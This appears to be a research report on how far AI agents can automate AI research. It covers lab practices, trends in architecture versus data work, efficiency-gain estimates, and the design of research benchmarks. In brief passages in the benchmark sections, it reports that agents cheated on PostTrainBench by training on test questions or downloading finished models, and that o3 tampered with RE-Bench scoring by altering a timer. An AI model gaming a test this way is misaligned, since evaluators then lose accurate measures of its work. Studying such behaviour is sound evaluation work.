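| 3 | 2 to 5 times as fast | 2 to 4 times as fast | 10 to 100 times as fast |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times as fast | 2 to 5 times as fast | Little effect |
| 5 | 5% faster | 10% to 15% faster | 5% faster |

Answers ranged from 5% to a hundredfold, so the average would mean little. Forethought recruited the participants through its professional networks and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect relatively fast progress.

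One view is that much coordination is overhead that exists because people have limited attention and different interests. A Forethought interviewee said that some parts of a company may do work of doubtful value, and that executives can become bottlenecks for information. AI workers might avoid some of these problems, especially if many of them were copies of one model. The decline in OpenAI's help requests supports this view for routine troubleshooting. But the same interviewee thought most progress came from exceptional experiments, which labs were running despite these problems. If so, removing the overhead might save a lot of labour without producing many more discoveries.

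The other view is that coordination involves the judgement that keeps a lab from wasting experiments. Forethought's interviewees noted that a "bug" can include asking the wrong question, in which case code that works perfectly may still produce a useless result. One of Owen's participants said that if an agent reports that a new architecture failed, the researcher has to decide whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake. Another argued that writing the code oneself is part of the research, because it reveals decisions that may matter when something goes wrong later.

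Agents still needed this kind of attention in 2026. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure doesn't separate corrections that saved a task from brief clarifications, so it only roughly indicates how much judgement people contributed.

Better judgement may also have limited value. One Forethought interviewee doubted that near-perfect choices of experiment would be much better than competent researchers' choices, partly because noisy results limit what anyone can learn. In the example of 1,000 ideas, someone who could reject half of the bad ones without testing them would save only about a fifth of the compute, because most of it goes to testing good ideas at large scale.

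Judgement would matter more if agents produced ideas faster than the lab acquired chips. With 10,000 ideas of the same quality and no more compute, the lab could not finish the first round of tests, so someone would have to choose which ideas to test.

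## Has the work moved away from architecture research?

A common view is that since about 2020, AI labs have shifted some of their effort from inventing model architectures to data, infrastructure and post-training.

A model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns its input into its output. Nearly all large language models use the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central part is attention, which compares each token with earlier ones to determine which ones matter.

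Architecture research can grow even as its share of the total effort shrinks. Suppose 20 of a lab's 100 researchers worked on architecture in 2020, and 60 of its 1,000 do in 2026. The share has fallen from 20% to 6%, but the number of people has tripled. Compute budgets have also grown. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. If architecture experiments took 10% of the 2024 budget, their share could have fallen to 5.6% a year later without any cut in spending on them.

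### Evidence for a shift

OpenAI was already reusing its architecture in 2020, when it gave GPT-3 the same kind of Transformer as GPT-2 apart from the attention patterns, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Meta did much the same with Llama 3 in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a standard Transformer that differs little from Llama 2's, and attributes the improvement mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale.

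Some labs reuse each other's designs. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, closely follows the structure of DeepSeek-V3. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses two of DeepSeek's attention methods, one that stores less information about each earlier token and one that selects only the most relevant tokens. *GLM-5* reports that switching to the second method took only a short warm-up and 20 billion tokens of further training, compared with 28.5 trillion for the base model.

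Reinforcement learning (RL) has meanwhile come to use much more compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.79 million GPU-hours of training, of which post-training took about 5,000, or 0.2%. That slightly understates the work, because DeepSeek-V3 also learned from the output of another DeepSeek model that had itself been trained with RL. But Beam's main RL run in 2026 took about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice as many as its pre-training.

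SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. This may not have been entirely by choice, since SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI had problems with pre-training, which it has since fixed.

More compute for RL doesn't necessarily mean more people working on it, because a lab can run more attempts at the same tasks. Job advertisements are more direct evidence about staff, and the labs advertise more jobs in post-training than in pre-training. But without a similar count from 2020, we can't tell how much the mix has changed.

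### Page counts in two DeepSeek reports

Technical reports give a rough idea of what a lab considers worth explaining. The table compares the lengths of the main chapters in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), measured from the first page of each chapter to the first page of the next. It leaves out the introductions, conclusions and appendices.

| Chapter | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 |
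|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 5 pages (17%) | 9 pages (24%) |
| Infrastructure | 10 pages (34%) | 9 pages (24%) |
| Pre-training | 7 pages (24%) | 4 pages (11%) |
| Post-training | 7 pages (24%) | 16 pages (42%) |
| Total | 29 pages | 38 pages |

Post-training grew the most, as the claim predicts, but architecture also grew. Half of the 16 pages on post-training in the newer report are test results. With test results excluded from both reports, post-training's share rises from 13% to 28% and architecture's from 22% to 31%.

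Page counts are weak evidence of effort. Each report has about a page or less on how DeepSeek built its pre-training data, but data work probably took up a much larger share of the staff's time. A new attention method needs several pages of equations even if only three people developed it. DeepSeek also had a reason to explain the V4 architecture at length, because efficient processing of long texts was the model's main selling point.

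The chapters also overlap. The V4 chapter on infrastructure includes sections on efficiently running the new optimizer, the new connections between layers and the new attention methods. An engineer who spent a year on this work would appear to have moved from architecture to infrastructure, although the work was needed only because the architecture had changed.

### Architecture work in 2025 and 2026

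Much recent architecture work is about handling long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. The model also keeps a cache of information about earlier tokens, which grows with the text. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates after each token.

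DeepSeek-V4 combines sparse attention with cache compression. With a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, and 10% of the cache. Some of the saving comes from storing numbers less precisely, but most models could not process such long texts at a reasonable cost without similar changes to attention or the cache. DeepSeek also changed how information passes between layers, but kept the Transformer and most of V3's mixture-of-experts design.

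Moonshot made larger changes for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use a form of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 can attend to every earlier token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). That proportion, about one in four, was the most common in the paper's census of 2026 models. K3 also has 896 experts and uses 16 of them at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over K2. Architecture accounts for only part of that improvement, because the figure also includes better training and data recipes, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

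Moonshot changed the structure again within months. In K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November, it replaced the attention method in those 24 layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a cleaner measurement, from swapping one form of linear attention for another in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 compared with the older method and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. A 2-point gain is not far above the 1.3-point difference between Olmo 3's two midtraining runs on identical data, but a 6-point gain would be large for a single change.

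Z.ai also tested alternatives before choosing DeepSeek's sparse attention for GLM-5. It took an existing model with 9 billion parameters and trained four versions that used less compute for attention, each on 190 billion tokens. On RULER, a test of long texts, the original model scored 75.3 at a length of 128,000 tokens. A version that limited every second layer to nearby text scored 44.9, and one that limited the best layers found by a search scored 69.6. In a separate experiment on another model, DeepSeek's sparse attention lowered the score by only 0.35 points.

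These trials used little compute. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

4 × 6 × 9 billion × 190 billion ≈ 4 × 10²² operations

for the four versions. GLM-5 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, so the same formula gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations for its base model. The four trials come to about 0.6% of that, although the formula leaves out some of the extra cost of long texts. A budget sorted by compute would hardly include them, yet someone had to design each version, write its code and interpret the results.

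Optimizers are a borderline case, because inventing one is closer to architecture research than to data work, even though an optimizer isn't part of a model's structure. DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and GLM-5 all use Muon, which adjusts whole matrices of parameters together, whereas the older optimizer Adam adjusts each parameter separately. At Z.ai, Muon worked badly with DeepSeek's memory-saving attention. A model using both scored 33.5 on HumanEval, a coding test, compared with 38.5 for one with an older type of attention. Applying Muon separately to each part of the attention calculation raised the score to 36.7.

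Muon is also hard to run on a large cluster, because it needs entire matrices that the training software may have split between GPUs. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck, because the software available at the time happened to store the data in a convenient way and Kimi's many small experts kept most of the matrices small. Later versions of the software dropped that storage method. Researching an optimizer and keeping it usable therefore both involve a good deal of infrastructure work.

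### Where the efficiency gains came from

Several studies have tried to measure how much each kind of improvement contributed to AI progress. They usually estimate how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same performance. If one change halves the compute and another cuts it to a third, together they make training up to six times as efficient. Because gains multiply, researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale.

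In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various improvements and extrapolated the results to the compute developers used in 2023. Their starting point was the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
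| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes in the estimate | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The share for the Transformer, for example, is

log 352 ÷ log 3,360 = 72%

The largest gain came from the Transformer, an architecture invented in 2017, and later changes to its parts added little. This fits the idea that architecture research brought smaller returns after 2020. A complete stop to this research would still be surprising, because another invention like the Transformer would bring a larger gain than years of small improvements.

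The estimate is shaky, however. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used results from hundreds of published models, attributed only about 20% of the gains to the Transformer. The results differ mainly because Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that this probably matters but objects that the study extends its measurements across about five orders of magnitude. The total has also changed between versions of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The conference listing gives 6,930 times, about double the newer figure.

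Another objection is that the study tested too few methods. A forum reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* counts six, out of more than 40 that the field has produced, and lists missing methods from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Gundlach and colleagues did include a rough allowance for mixture-of-experts models, based on other papers. But their study stops at 2023, so it can't show whether the attention methods of 2025 and 2026 matter.

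Other writers think data explains most of the recent gains. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience in the field that better data has helped far more than most architectural improvements of the past few years, including finer-grained experts and perhaps Muon. Beren's main exceptions are midtraining and RL with checkable answers, both of which depend heavily on data.

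Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested a similar idea directly. They trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

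But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, and Llama 3's training used nearly 4 million times as many. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room for more text of mixed quality. They also argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by preventing instability and reducing the memory and communication a run needs. An efficiency test on small models would not measure that benefit.

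None of these studies measures staff effort. Suppose 10 people spend a year on architecture and double a model's efficiency, while 40 people working on data also double it. Each group contributed half of the gain, but data took 80% of the labour. Failed projects can widen this gap between effort and gain, because they take time and add nothing to the gain. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some of the best ideas look modest in small models, architecture research may need more effort per success than it used to, because researchers have to test ideas at larger scales to recognise the good ones.

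### How labs divide compute between experiments and final runs

Compute budgets at least include spending on failed work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research compute went to the final training runs of released models. For the two Chinese companies, they took total spending from stock-market filings and calculated the cost of the final runs from estimates of each model's training compute.

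| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The margins of error are wide. For example, about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. GPUs also tend to sit idle more during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

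These figures are good evidence that labs spend heavily on finding out what works, but they group experiments on architecture, data and RL together. Like other compute figures, they are also a poor guide to how staff spend their time.

### Differences between labs

Labs with less compute have a stronger reason to look for efficient architectures. In one year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took less than a tenth of the GPU-hours of the largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits this to DeepSeek-V3's attention method, mixture-of-experts design and use of less precise numbers. Much of the evidence that architecture research continues comes from Chinese labs like these, which also publish far more than their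 American competitors.

American labs may be doing similar work in secret, because a better architecture is valuable and a competitor could copy it from a good description. But they have the same reason to hide their data methods. OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out both the architecture and how the dataset was built, so secrecy doesn't clearly bias the public record toward either kind of work. There are small signs that architectures are still changing. For example, Anthropic's advertisement for RL engineers includes adapting the fine-tuning software to new model architectures.

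The claim fits Meta in 2024 and OpenAI during its 18 months on GPT-4o fairly well. It fits DeepSeek and Moonshot poorly, because new architectures remain central to each of their major releases even though post-training has grown. Z.ai is in between, since it borrows its main attention methods but does substantial work to test and adapt them. There is too little public evidence to judge Anthropic or Google.

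Architecture research has probably become a smaller share of the industry's work since 2020, mostly because post-training, RL environments and infrastructure have grown. There is no good evidence that the amount of architecture research has fallen, and it may well have increased, because research budgets like OpenAI's have grown so fast.

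## Where do research benchmarks get their tasks?

Benchmark designers mostly adapt their tasks from competitions, published papers, open-source code and small public training problems. Writing a research task from scratch is slow, because someone has to define the problem, prepare the data and confirm that a good solution exists. Some evaluators still write their own, and labs can also draw on their private research.

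### Competitions

Kaggle is a website that runs machine learning competitions, each with a problem, a dataset, a scoring rule and a leaderboard that ranks the entries. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 of these contests into tasks for agents, to test the everyday skills of engineers at frontier labs.

The tasks in MLE-bench come from a list of 5,673 completed Kaggle contests. Excluding community contests, which are less carefully checked for quality, left 586. Engineers then went through these by hand and rejected contests that had little to do with modern machine learning, or whose grading or test data they couldn't recreate. This left 75, or 1.3% of the original list.

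An agent has 24 hours and one GPU for each contest. It has to train a separate model to make the predictions and may not look up solutions online. Its score is the share of contests in which its entry would have won at least a bronze medal on the original human leaderboard. In a contest with 1,000 or more teams, that means finishing in the top 10%. People often had weeks or months for the same contest, but agents can use methods that didn't exist when it was held.

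In 2024 the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% of attempts. A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported the top result in 33 of the 75 contests. Some tasks are now saturated, meaning the best models score too highly to be told apart. OpenAI has replaced saturated or uninformative contests with problems from 2025 and 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The revised version has 72 tasks and ranks each solution against strong AI-generated solutions instead of human entries. OpenAI considers this version more informative than the original but closer to saturation.

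### Published papers

Other benchmarks test whether agents can reproduce research. In *PaperBench* (2025), agents must reproduce 20 papers from scratch. The papers come from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, and were among those the conference chose for talks or special attention. The benchmark's designers worked with the papers' authors to write rubrics that break each reproduction into small requirements. The rubrics for two of the papers have 172 and 1,471 entries. A language model grades each entry, and the final score is a weighted combination of these grades.

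One entry requires code that runs a named model on a named dataset and grades its predictions by exact match. The original researchers had to choose the model, the dataset and the measure, but the agent can read those choices in the paper.

Running every experiment is expensive, so there is a lighter version that checks the code without running it, as *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) explains. For o1, the designers of PaperBench estimated the relationship between the two versions as

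full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

so a code-only score of 40% corresponds to a full score of about 23%. The correlation was only 0.48, which means that the code-only score accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. Code that looks right to a grader often doesn't produce the paper's results.

CORE-Bench is an easier test of reproduction, because agents receive the original code and data. MLR-Bench uses 201 topics from research workshops and has a language model grade the resulting papers. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends paper reproduction to other sciences. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AIRS-Bench, which provides data but no starting code. Agents have 24 hours on one GPU, and their scores depend partly on how close they come to the best published result.

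Turning papers into tasks by hand takes a lot of work, and *RSI-Forge* (2026) describes a way to automate it. The system picks a research problem from a paper and builds a package with an objective, a simple working solution, code that generates the data, a compute budget and an automatic scorer. It also reimplements the paper's method to measure how well that method performs. The agent is given the problem but has to find its own method, because it never sees the paper or the reimplementation.

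### Open-source code and official recipes

Public code is a better source of engineering problems. For *Φ-Bench*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,260 papers and 1,852 code repositories on the software that trains and serves language models. They generated 5,215 candidate tasks from this material and kept 85, or 1.6%. For some tasks, they undid a real improvement that the agent must make again, as in the billing example. For others, they removed a section of working code that the agent must rewrite.

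Of the 85 tasks, 55 involve a single kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. Another 20 require adding a feature across several files. The last 10 are the most open-ended, because the agent has to speed up a whole system without being told what is slow. Every task runs on one GPU.

The best model in September 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 36.53%, but this doesn't mean that it did worse than the original engineers on most tasks. In the tasks about speed, an agent that only matches the reference solution scores zero. If the reference makes a program *r* times as fast and the agent makes it *s* times as fast, the score is

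score = ln(*s* ÷ *r*) ÷ ln(*r*)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Suppose the reference solution makes a program 1.5 times as fast. An agent that makes it 1.8 times as fast scores 0.45, and one that makes it 2.25 times as fast scores 1.

*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its 20 tasks from official instructions for running published models. Agents have eight hours to make the system faster without lowering the quality of its output. Sixteen tasks are about serving models and four about training them. The largest serving task uses 32 chips in four machines, and one training task uses 16 GPUs in two machines. Few other benchmarks include training on more than one machine.

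GPT-6 Astra made 16 of the 20 systems more than 10% faster, with a median improvement of 33%, and used less than half of its time on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 8 of the 10 systems it completed, and safety-policy errors stopped it from completing the other 10. Each model had only one attempt per task. The official instructions left much room for improvement. For example, the system serving Kimi K3 began at 13% of its estimated maximum speed. Many of the gains came from established techniques, such as speculative decoding, in which a system drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them. Of the 23 submissions that used speculative decoding, 22 achieved speedups of more than 10%.

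### Speed contests and small training problems

NanoGPT is a short public program for training a small language model. In "speedruns", people compete to reach a set quality in the least time, which makes the contest easy to turn into a benchmark. OpenAI gives an agent one H100 GPU and calculates

score = (baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, equivalent to cutting a 60-minute run to about 17 minutes. In a separate large-scale experiment by the company Prime Intellect, agents beat the human baseline. OpenAI warns that success on such a small model doesn't show that an agent can design and operate a frontier training run.

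KernelBench contains smaller problems. According to *Infrathon* (2026), agents rewrite calculations from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, as GPU kernels. They are scored on whether the kernels give correct results and how much faster they run. The easiest tasks cover one operation, harder ones cover a block of a Transformer, and the hardest cover a complete model producing its output.

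*PostTrainBench* (2026) has a broader task. An agent receives a small pre-trained model, a test to improve it on, 10 hours and one H100 GPU. The agent has to find or generate the training data, choose a method and train the model. *RSI-Master* (2026) lists the seven target tests, which cover school and competition mathematics, science, medicine, writing, coding and calling software functions. The human baseline is the official post-trained version of the same kind of model.

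When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for one model, Qwen3-4B. The untrained version scores 4.52%, GPT-5.6 Sol raised this to 36.48%, and the official version scores 44.81%. The agent had therefore closed

(36.48 − 4.52) ÷ (44.81 − 4.52) = 79%

of the gap. The average hides large differences. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official version at using software functions, by 93.5% to 84%, but scored only 13.6% in writing, compared with 49.2%. The comparison also favours the agent, which trains for one test at a time, whereas the official version has to be useful for everything.

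Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model. OpenAI uses a shorter version with a five-hour limit and 12 combinations of model and test. It gives a score of zero to any attempt that an AI judge classifies as cheating.

### Tasks written by evaluators

METR's RE-Bench consists of seven research engineering tasks, and human experts and agents both have up to eight hours per attempt. One task is to design and train a language model with restrictions on its architecture, and another is to repair a faulty checkpoint. RE-Bench compares people and agents more fairly than a Kaggle leaderboard does because both work on the same problem under similar limits. Even a carefully written scorer can have weaknesses, though. In 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at a task to speed up a GPU calculation, in some cases by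 altering the timer to record an implausibly short time.

Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) wrote six larger tasks for *Singularity-Bench*, each covering a different part of building an agent. The agents being tested start from minimal code and have no internet access. Their results are compared with those of software that large teams have developed over years, running on the same hardware. The last column of the table shows Claude Opus 5.5's result divided by the human baseline, except in pre-training, where a lower result is better and the ratio is reversed.

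| Task | GPUs and time limit | Human baseline | Opus 5.5 compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-train a small language model | 4 for 12 hours | OLMo 2 recipe | 1.11 |
| Midtrain a model to prepare it for RL | 4 for 12 hours | PRISM data mixture | 1.82 |
| Train a coding agent with RL | 4 for 12 hours | Miles | 0.99 |
| Serve a model with 320 billion parameters | 4 for 12 hours | SGLang | 1.41 |
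| Build the software that operates a coding agent | 1 for 6 hours | Claude Code | 1.07 |
| Serve 28 models on a cluster | 16 for 4 hours | Nvidia Dynamo | 1.11 |
| Average | | | 1.25 |

Opus 5.5 matched or beat the baseline on every task in the benchmark, which was published in November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.97, and the ten agents other than Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60. More than half of Opus 5.5's lead over the baseline comes from midtraining, where 97% of its data was worked reasoning. Five other agents did worse on this task than a mixture with equal amounts of every dataset. The scores have no upper limit, so better models can still improve on them.

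The human baselines are strong but not tailored to the tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran published recipes and standard software within the time limits, while the agents could design everything around one score. A team of experts given 12 hours and the same goal might have done better than the recipe.

Several benchmarks from 2026 test data work on its own. In Curation-Bench, the agent selects training data while the model, training method and tests stay the same. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reports that agents matched strong human-designed methods when they could select only a small amount of data, but they mostly adjusted one approach slightly and seldom explored others. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), the agent also creates the data. Feedback from earlier rounds did not consistently help it make better data.

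*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) removes more of the routine engineering. Agents can order training, inference and evaluation as ready-made services, with a budget of $500 per run, and can change both the data and the software around the model. Opus 5 did best, closing an average of 48% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one on five tests. Agent² RL-Bench, described in *RSI-Env* (2026), instead tests whether agents can design and run the RL training themselves.

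### Labs' private tasks

A lab can also make tests from its own past problems. OpenAI built one from 41 bugs in its research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to solving 32 of the bugs. The test also includes six tasks in which a model must rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without being told what to look for.

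OpenAI chose debugging partly because it can require searching through a lot of information without new infrastructure. In another private test, models must write fast kernels for OpenAI's own chips. The suite also includes OpenAI's versions of the NanoGPT, PostTrainBench and MLE-bench tasks, but no test of reproducing papers.

Even private tests become outdated. OpenAI stopped using Monorepo-Bench because it was becoming saturated. It dropped another test, OPQA, after finding that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Outsiders would have struggled to find that mistake because they can't see the questions. *ARE-bench* (2026) is a published benchmark that draws on a similar source population, using real researchers' sessions and workspaces.

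### How tasks get selected

Outsiders can repeat a benchmark's results only if its material is public, but a model may have been trained on public solutions. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could reproduce rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset from memory. They found no sign that familiarity with the contests had raised GPT-4o's scores, though this doesn't rule out the problem for later models. Φ-Bench blocks internet access and hides each repository's history, which prevents agents from looking up the answer but doesn't remove anything the model learned during training.

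Tasks also can't require too much computing, because they have to be run many times. One pass through MLE-bench takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and Chan and colleagues usually did three. Evaluating one agent on Singularity-Bench takes about 350 hours on much faster chips. The table shows the most computing an agent can use on a single task.

| Benchmark | Chips and time limit | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | 1 for 10 hours | 10 |
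| MLE-bench | 1 for 24 hours | 24 |
| AIRS-Bench | 1 for 24 hours | 24 |
| Singularity-Bench | 16 for 4 hours | 64 |
| RSIBench-Infra | 32 for 8 hours | 256 |

Even the largest of these budgets is below the 288 GPU-hours that Hugging Face used for one standard data ablation, although the chips differ.

Short tasks are cheaper, and they make it possible to pay experts to attempt the same tasks for comparison. Chan and colleagues judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 60 of the 75 contests in MLE-bench in 10 hours or less, not counting training time. Tasks also have to be self-contained, because everything the agent needs must fit in its container. This excludes problems that require asking a colleague or waiting for a supplier.

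Automatic scoring excludes still more tasks. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) argues that research on self-improving AI is limited more by the need for results that a program can check than by the subject of the work. Language models can grade reports and papers, but they have the weaknesses of rubric graders.

Finally, as with RL tasks, designers want evidence that a task has a solution. In Φ-Bench, the reference solution to a speed task must make the program at least 1.1 times as fast, which excludes problems that nobody has solved. Singularity-Bench requires only a baseline, so an agent can find a better solution than any known one.

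### What a contest or paper leaves out

OpenVaccine, one of the contests in MLE-bench, was about predicting how mRNA vaccines degrade. The contest came with the question, the data and the score already chosen. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI research may not begin with a clear problem, and that finding the right data and measure can be part of the work.

Papers leave out much of the research that led to them. Suppose a researcher spends two months choosing a question, one month collecting data, three months on nine methods that fail and one month on a tenth that works. The paper describes the question, the data and the tenth method. An agent that reproduces the paper repeats roughly the last month of a seven-month project. It will probably have some failures, but it starts with a method that is known to work. If Shazeer's estimate of a 2% success rate is about right, about 49 ideas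 fail for each one that succeeds.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents that were given only a research question. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers, and the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for GPUs. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help. The researchers who had written the two papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

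The agents proposed ideas similar to the researchers' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and stronger models have appeared since. The researchers had also already done one of the hardest parts, finding a question worth months of work.

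## Which parts of the work do benchmarks cover, and which do they miss?

Most research benchmarks start after somebody has chosen the question, and many end when the code works. To see what else benchmarks miss, researchers have to sort benchmark tasks and real work into the same categories.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared agent benchmarks with work across the whole US economy. They gathered 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and had GPT-5 match a sample of the tasks to occupations and skills in O\*NET. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with about 90% of them. Computing and mathematics jobs make up 7.6% of US employment but account for by far the largest share of the benchmark tasks. Only 1.4% of the tasks involve management, although 88% of managers' work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute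 the imbalance mostly to convenience, because designers favour tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results.

The 43 benchmarks include MLE-bench, whose tasks use 8 of the 41 skills in the study, and CORE-Bench, whose tasks use 2. But skills such as "getting information" are too broad to distinguish filtering web pages from repairing a cluster. Epoch AI's six phases distinguish these kinds of work better.

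### Tests of work that seems to be missing

Work missing from MLE-bench or PaperBench may still appear in a benchmark from another field. For example, engineers who run large online services face some of the same problems as engineers who run training clusters, and several benchmarks test the work of running online services.

In *SREGym* (2026), an agent has up to 30 minutes to find the cause of a failure in a cloud system and repair it. Stratus, an agent designed for this, did both in 40% to 55% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on whether unrelated disturbances happened at the same time. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), the agent has to find the code that caused a real failure in a distributed system, which is software that runs across many machines. Agents had particular trouble when the evidence was weak or the fault involved several components. *DDBench* (2026) also covers bugs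 in distributed systems, with a limit of 30 minutes and $5 of model use per bug.

A training run is also a distributed system, but *When Log Parsing Removes What Matters* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier benchmarks of this kind mostly use systems without GPUs. For its own benchmark, GF-Bench, the team ran 220 short jobs that imitated training on two GPUs. One of the GPUs ran out of memory in 60 jobs, and one was persistently slow in another 60. GPT-5.4 then had to judge from the communication logs whether a job was normal.

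Given one labelled example of each kind, GPT-5.4 caught 58 of the 60 faulty jobs in the test half of the data, with no false alarms. When a standard program condensed the logs first, the model missed all 30 memory failures, apparently because the condensed logs no longer showed which GPU had written each message. GPT-5.4 only had to classify a finished log, not locate the broken part or get the job running again. *ARGUS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that confirming the cause of a problem still depends on engineers' expertise, although agents shortened diagnosis from tens of minutes to minutes in early trials.

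Serving is much better covered. According to *ServerBench* (2026), ISO-Bench compares agents' attempts to speed up two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, with experts' versions, and SWE-Serve tests whether agents can add features to SGLang. *InferenceBench* (2026) scores complete servers on how fast they read prompts, generate answers and handle many requests at once. In *ServerBench*, an agent's server has to earn as much as possible per dollar of cost while keeping delays within a limit.

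Tests of building RL environments are rarer, although *AutoGym* (2026) argues that environments now limit progress more than the learning algorithm does. This claim also supports the case for the paper's own system, which generates environments. *VerifierBench* (2026) covers one part of the job, writing grader programs, by checking whether graders written by 19 models reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

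Some newer data benchmarks are closer to a lab's problem than PostTrainBench, in which an agent trains a model for one test at a time. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) requires agents to improve a model in several subjects at once, then uses further tests to check whether the improvement is general. *AutoData* (2026) has agents write and test programs that select pre-training data. *AAAR-1.0* covers design and analysis by having models design an experiment for a given idea and look for weaknesses in papers.

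### The six phases compared

The table lists these tests, and some from the previous section, alongside evidence that each kind of work matters. "Close" means agents work on a lab's real problems. "Partial" means they do the same kind of work on a smaller system or with the goal already chosen. "Slight" means they do only one part of the work, or similar work on a different kind of system. A question mark means there is too little public information to be confident.

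| Part of the work | Evidence that it matters | Benchmarks that sample it | How closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's managers increasingly hire for judgement | RSIGym, through choices about a $500 budget | Slight? |
| Design | Six of eight researchers interviewed in 2024 stressed planning | *AAAR-1.0*, MLR-Bench | Partial? |
| Build: data | 40 of Olmo 3's 67 authors worked on data | Curation-Bench, RSIBench-Data, *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Partial |
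| Build: environments and graders | Beam's main RL run used nearly a million tasks | *VerifierBench* | Slight |
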